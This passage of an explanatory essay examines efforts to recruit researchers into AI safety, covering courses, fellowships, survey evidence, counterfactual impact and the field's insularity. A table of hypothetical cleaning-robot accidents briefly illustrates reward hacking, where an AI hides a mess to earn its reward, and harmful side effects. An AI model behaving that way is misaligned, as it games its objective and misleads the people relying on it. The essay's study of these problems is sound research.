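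Finally, a frightening message might make Joe give up, as Piotr has. The little evidence there is suggests the opposite. Johanna found that people who read the frightening article were more likely than those who read nothing to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks, though the effect was small and these were only intentions. A better test would ask people, before and after a warning, whether they think anyone can still prevent a catastrophe. Kestin and Soares didn't ask their audience that, so nobody knows whether the people who raised their estimates left determined to act or convinced that it was too late.

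## What has been done to draw researchers into safety work, and did it succeed?

A warning can convince a researcher that AI is dangerous without giving her anything to do about it. Field-building is supposed to supply the work. Suppose Mina is finishing a doctorate in computer vision and finds the warnings plausible. Before she can become a safety researcher she needs four things:

1. A problem she recognises as research. She can't run an experiment on "stop superintelligence from killing everyone", but she can find out why an image classifier is confident about pictures unlike any it has seen before.
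2. A first project, small enough to finish in a few months, and an experienced person to tell her when she is going wrong.
3. Money, because she has to pay rent while she learns.
4. Standing. If conferences reject the work and employers ignore it, she will go back to computer vision.

Each step depends on the others. A stipend does little for a researcher without a mentor, and a researcher who has written a good first paper still needs funding to write a second.

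Field-builders also need a reason to recruit researchers instead of doing research themselves. They usually argue that someone who recruits two people like herself achieves more than she could alone. *Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game* compares this to a pyramid scheme, because if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

### From extinction to a cleaning robot

The best-known attempt at the first step is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They used the example of an office cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident.

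| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because going round it takes longer |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess because it earns its reward for not seeing any |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Unsafe exploration | Try a new way of mopping and put the wet mop in a socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits learnt in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

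The robot that hides the mess is a minor example of the problem Russell worried about, an AI that follows its instructions too literally. For each problem, Amodei and his colleagues suggested experiments that an ordinary laboratory could run. They thought this work didn't require talk of extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

Four years later, the extreme scenarios were still largely missing from technical work. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk at length. They suggested four reasons:

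1. Humanity's survival involves so many people, now and in the future, that it is a difficult goal for any one researcher to pursue.
2. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their own work might do.
3. Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, so researchers explain it in terms of those.
4. The public first met the idea as science fiction, which put some academics off.

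None of these reasons is indifference. Critch and Krueger cite *Concrete Problems* as an example of the third. They see the overlap as an advantage because it lets people who care about different problems work together, but it also means a researcher can spend years on AI safety without having to think about extinction.

A field-builder doesn't always have to change a sceptic's mind. Ruth, the sceptic, could work on reward hacking simply because a robot that hides messes is a bad product. To be useful for safety, though, her solution would have to keep working on systems far more capable than the ones she tested. Critch and Krueger warn that a method that works today but fails on stronger AI could give people a false sense of security.

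They then described 29 research directions and the possible bad side effects of each. However, they wrote mainly for researchers already interested in existential safety, and said they were not trying to convince anyone that catastrophe was likely.

### What researchers liked reading

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tested how to introduce AI safety to researchers like Mina. They chose authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 28 of those authors read or watched the same eight introductions and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

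| Overall rank | Introduction | By |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "More is Different for AI" | Jacob Steinhardt, machine-learning researcher |
| 2 | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Vael Gates, who is not an AI researcher |
| 3 | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Sam Bowman, language-model researcher |
| 4 | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI |
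| 5 | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Stuart Russell, AI researcher |
| 6 | "Current work in AI Alignment" | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher |
| 7 | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at a grant-making foundation |
| 8 | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher |

Technical introductions by machine-learning researchers generally did best. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. The pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith came last. Gates and Burns noticed that people in effective altruism tend to like these pieces, so field-builders who recommended their own favourites would have chosen badly.

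The study was a small pilot, so chance could explain the gaps between neighbouring ranks. Participants could also see who had written each piece, so they may have been responding partly to reputation. Gates's talk is an exception, but it may not be very informative, because Gates was also running the survey and had not yet paid the participants, which could have influenced their ratings.

The more serious problem is that researchers can like an introduction without being persuaded by it. Commenters on the study's LessWrong version pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and says nothing explicit about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith are among the most direct. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on with the same career. Another thought that a gentle introduction might make people more open to the harder argument months later.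 Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind, so they couldn't tell which commenter was right.

Conversations about AI risk may influence researchers more than reading does. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*. That effect could range from a slight doubt to a change of career.

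### The ways in

Mina would probably start with a course. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that grew out of reading groups in Cambridge, ran an alignment course in early 2023 with eight weeks of reading and online discussion, followed by a four-week project. The course took about four hours a week. BlueDot Impact says it has now trained over 7,000 people, although some of them studied biosecurity.

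University student groups also run reading groups, and ML4Good holds free eight-day bootcamps for about 20 people each. These give Mina a problem to work on and some company, but they don't pay her a salary.

A fellowship can pay a researcher to work on safety. MATS, one of the most prestigious, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher and provides a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and MATS made about 120 offers. Anthropic and OpenAI now run their own fellowships, which *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* lists among the most competitive.

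Academic workshops help make AI safety a respected research field. They let newcomers present early results to established researchers, and a workshop at a major conference shows doctoral supervisors that the subject counts as computer science. Governments give the field a different kind of standing by hiring for it. The UK's AI Security Institute employs researchers to test advanced models, so people can now work on AI safety as civil servants.

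Companies that build AI offer two kinds of safety job, according to MATS Research's interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The first is exploring new methods, and the second is building those methods into the models customers use. People in the second job have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Companies usually fill that job with their own engineers, so Mina would have a better chance at the first.

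### About 1,100 people

*Safety Research & Resources*, a partly machine-written wiki, estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. These figures cover organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so they miss many university researchers who work on the same problems under another name. They probably also include some staff who do other things.

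For comparison, the UCL survey went out to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The 600 technical safety researchers would be about 0.6% of that number. Even if there were five times as many, only about one AI researcher in thirty would work on safety.

The field is growing, but AI research may be growing faster. According to the wiki, technical safety staff is growing by 21% a year, while the research that safety researchers have to keep up with is growing by 30% to 40%. At 21%, there would be about 2.6 times as many safety researchers in five years. If the rest of AI research grew by 30% a year, safety's share of all AI research would still fall by almost a third over that time.

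Donors have put at least $70 million into programmes that train people for AI safety. That is a lot for a field of this size, but $70 million is less than a thousandth of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised by going public.

The field may now need something other than more training places. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number working in the whole field a year earlier. That total counts some people twice, because people often do more than one fellowship. Many fellowships still accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

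The field lacks senior people. MATS Research's interviewees said that each experienced researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations look for recruits who need almost no supervision. AI is making it harder for beginners to find work. Senior engineers can spot bad AI-written code that junior ones often accept, and employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

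A student can't become an experienced researcher in a three-month fellowship. The quickest way to get more experienced researchers into safety work would be to recruit them from other parts of AI, but they mostly put other worries first.

### Would they have come anyway?

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is the clearest account of who takes these courses. It compares the plans 342 students gave in their applications with what they were doing about two years later.

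| Students on the 2022 course | Number |
|---|---|
| Already worked on AI safety | 18 |
| Wanted to, and later did | 85 |
| Had no stated interest in such a career, but later worked on AI safety | 20 |
| Not working on it in 2024 | 219 |

The number of students working on AI safety rose from 18 to 123, but 85 of the 105 newcomers had wanted to do so before the course began. The other 20 are the ones whose priorities the course most likely changed, and BlueDot Impact believes that most of them would not otherwise be in the field. The course cost about £440 per student, which is roughly £1,400 for each newcomer, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

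Even those 20 may not all have been indifferent. Some had made no career plans, and a person can worry about AI without wanting to work on it.

Other programmes choose people who already care. ML4Good asks for applicants who are motivated by AI safety and have taken a first step, such as finishing a course. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an analysis of its applications, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants whose fit with the programme's mission was in the top fifth, and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Field-building of this kind helps worried people act, but it does little for Lars, who doesn't mind if machines replace us, or for Joe, who can't take an unpaid course while he is behind on his rent.

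Most programmes instead measure success by where their participants end up working. MATS reports that 80% of its graduates from before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Christopher Clay found a similar share in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes. He calls the figure rough because he relied on LinkedIn profiles and had no formal definition of safety work.

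The 80% figure could mislead. Suppose a fellowship accepts 100 people and narrowly rejects another 100, and 18 months later 80 of the first group and 60 of the second work on AI safety. The fellowship would account for only about 20 of those 80 careers. If only 140 jobs were available, it may have changed who got them without adding any researchers.

No programme seems to have published such a comparison. The closest thing is an outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, where people work on research projects in small teams. Holton and Yagudin, in *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, say that the camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and that both directors of their firm had attended the camp. Their team looked up the careers of 101 participants instead of relying on a survey, which avoids hearing only from satisfied people. But they had to judge for themselves whether each person would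 have succeeded without the camp.

Asking participants what they would have done otherwise gives weaker evidence. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows, who could choose several answers, 24% said they might have done alignment research alone, 13% that they might have done it with a mentor, and 21% that they might have worked for a technology company on something else. So the programme probably diverted some people from other careers and gave others a mentor and a place to work on research they would have attempted anyway.

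Better evidence would be easy to collect. Fellowships score their applicants, and those who just miss the cut-off are probably about as good as those who just make it. Researchers could later compare the two groups' jobs and publications, without turning away anyone the programme would have accepted. They would need to combine data from several programmes, because each has only a few dozen applicants near the cut-off.

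Such a study would still miss some of what fellowships do. The best fellows are far above the cut-off, and one of them may contribute more than a dozen others. Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow, says that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. If AI could become dangerous within a few years, it is also worth paying to bring in a researcher in 2026 who would otherwise have arrived in 2028.

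### When safety researchers make AI more powerful

Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, lists three complaints about growing the field quickly: there are too few jobs for the recruits, some of them will end up making AI more capable, and naive or deferential newcomers will lower the quality of the field's thinking. Kidd, who helps run MATS, considers all three real concerns and says the programme has tried to pursue as many lines of research at once as its supply of mentors and good applicants allows.

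The complaint about capabilities is the most serious because it implies that field-building could make things worse. In August 2025, commenters on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* put the share of MATS alumni working on capabilities at 10% and on safety at 80%. Clay estimated, more roughly, that 4.5% of fellows worked at frontier AI companies outside their safety teams.

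With eight people in safety for every one in capabilities, a programme does harm overall only if the capabilities worker does more than eight times as much harm as each safety worker does good. That seems unlikely for a typical engineer, because a big AI company would probably have hired somebody similar instead, but it is more plausible for an unusually gifted one. The safety workers also need to be doing useful work that nobody else would have done, which the employment figures don't measure.

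Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, goes further and objects to recruiting for Anthropic at all. She thinks such training may do more harm than good. Most of these statistics count a safety researcher at Anthropic as a success, but the researcher also helps the company release its next model and look responsible. People who think safety researchers need access to the most capable models will see the same job as a benefit. The statistics can't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides differ on whether Anthropic should be building advanced AI at all.

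Safety research can also make AI more powerful without anybody changing jobs. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and others trained an AI by asking people which of two attempts at a task was better. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was an early attempt at scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success drew billions of dollars into AI. Defenders of the work reply that companies would soon have found some other way to make chatbots useful, and that researchers needed a simple method before they could develop better ones.

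Programmes can send fewer people into capabilities work by admitting only those who are already worried about AI, and MATS has considered filtering applicants more strictly for this reason. But stricter filtering also excludes more of the indifferent researchers a programme could reach. A course meant to change minds has to accept some people who may use what they learn on a capabilities team.

### A small circle

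Critics also worry about who does the recruiting. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community built on effective altruism, concern about existential risk, and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Based on a study of the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, the paper argues that its recruitment and research reinforce each other.

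A student might join a university group, read the recommended books, take career advice from the same circle and then write papers that the next student reads. In this way, hundreds of people may agree that AI threatens humanity without having reached that view independently. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture before they can evaluate its claims about AI, especially now that its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

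Other evidence supports part of this picture. MATS Research found that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) notes that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices. Good researchers who aren't part of those conversations are at a disadvantage. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, safety researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

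The money also comes from few funders. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community through his FTX Future Fund, which dissolved within a year when his exchange went bankrupt. MATS Research says it could not run its upcoming programmes without three philanthropic funders, and Żurek counts only a few dozen people worldwide who decide on AI safety grants. Researchers who depend on so few funders have a reason to choose problems those funders like.

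None of this shows that the community is wrong about AI. Most new fields begin with a small group of people who know one another, and a closed circle can still have a good argument. Some people with no tie to effective altruism are also worried, including senators and the researchers in the Cybernews survey who thought self-improving AI could soon pose a major risk. But the field is short of experienced researchers, and a narrow circle makes them harder to recruit, because those working elsewhere in AI are the least likely to have a friend inside who can recommend them.
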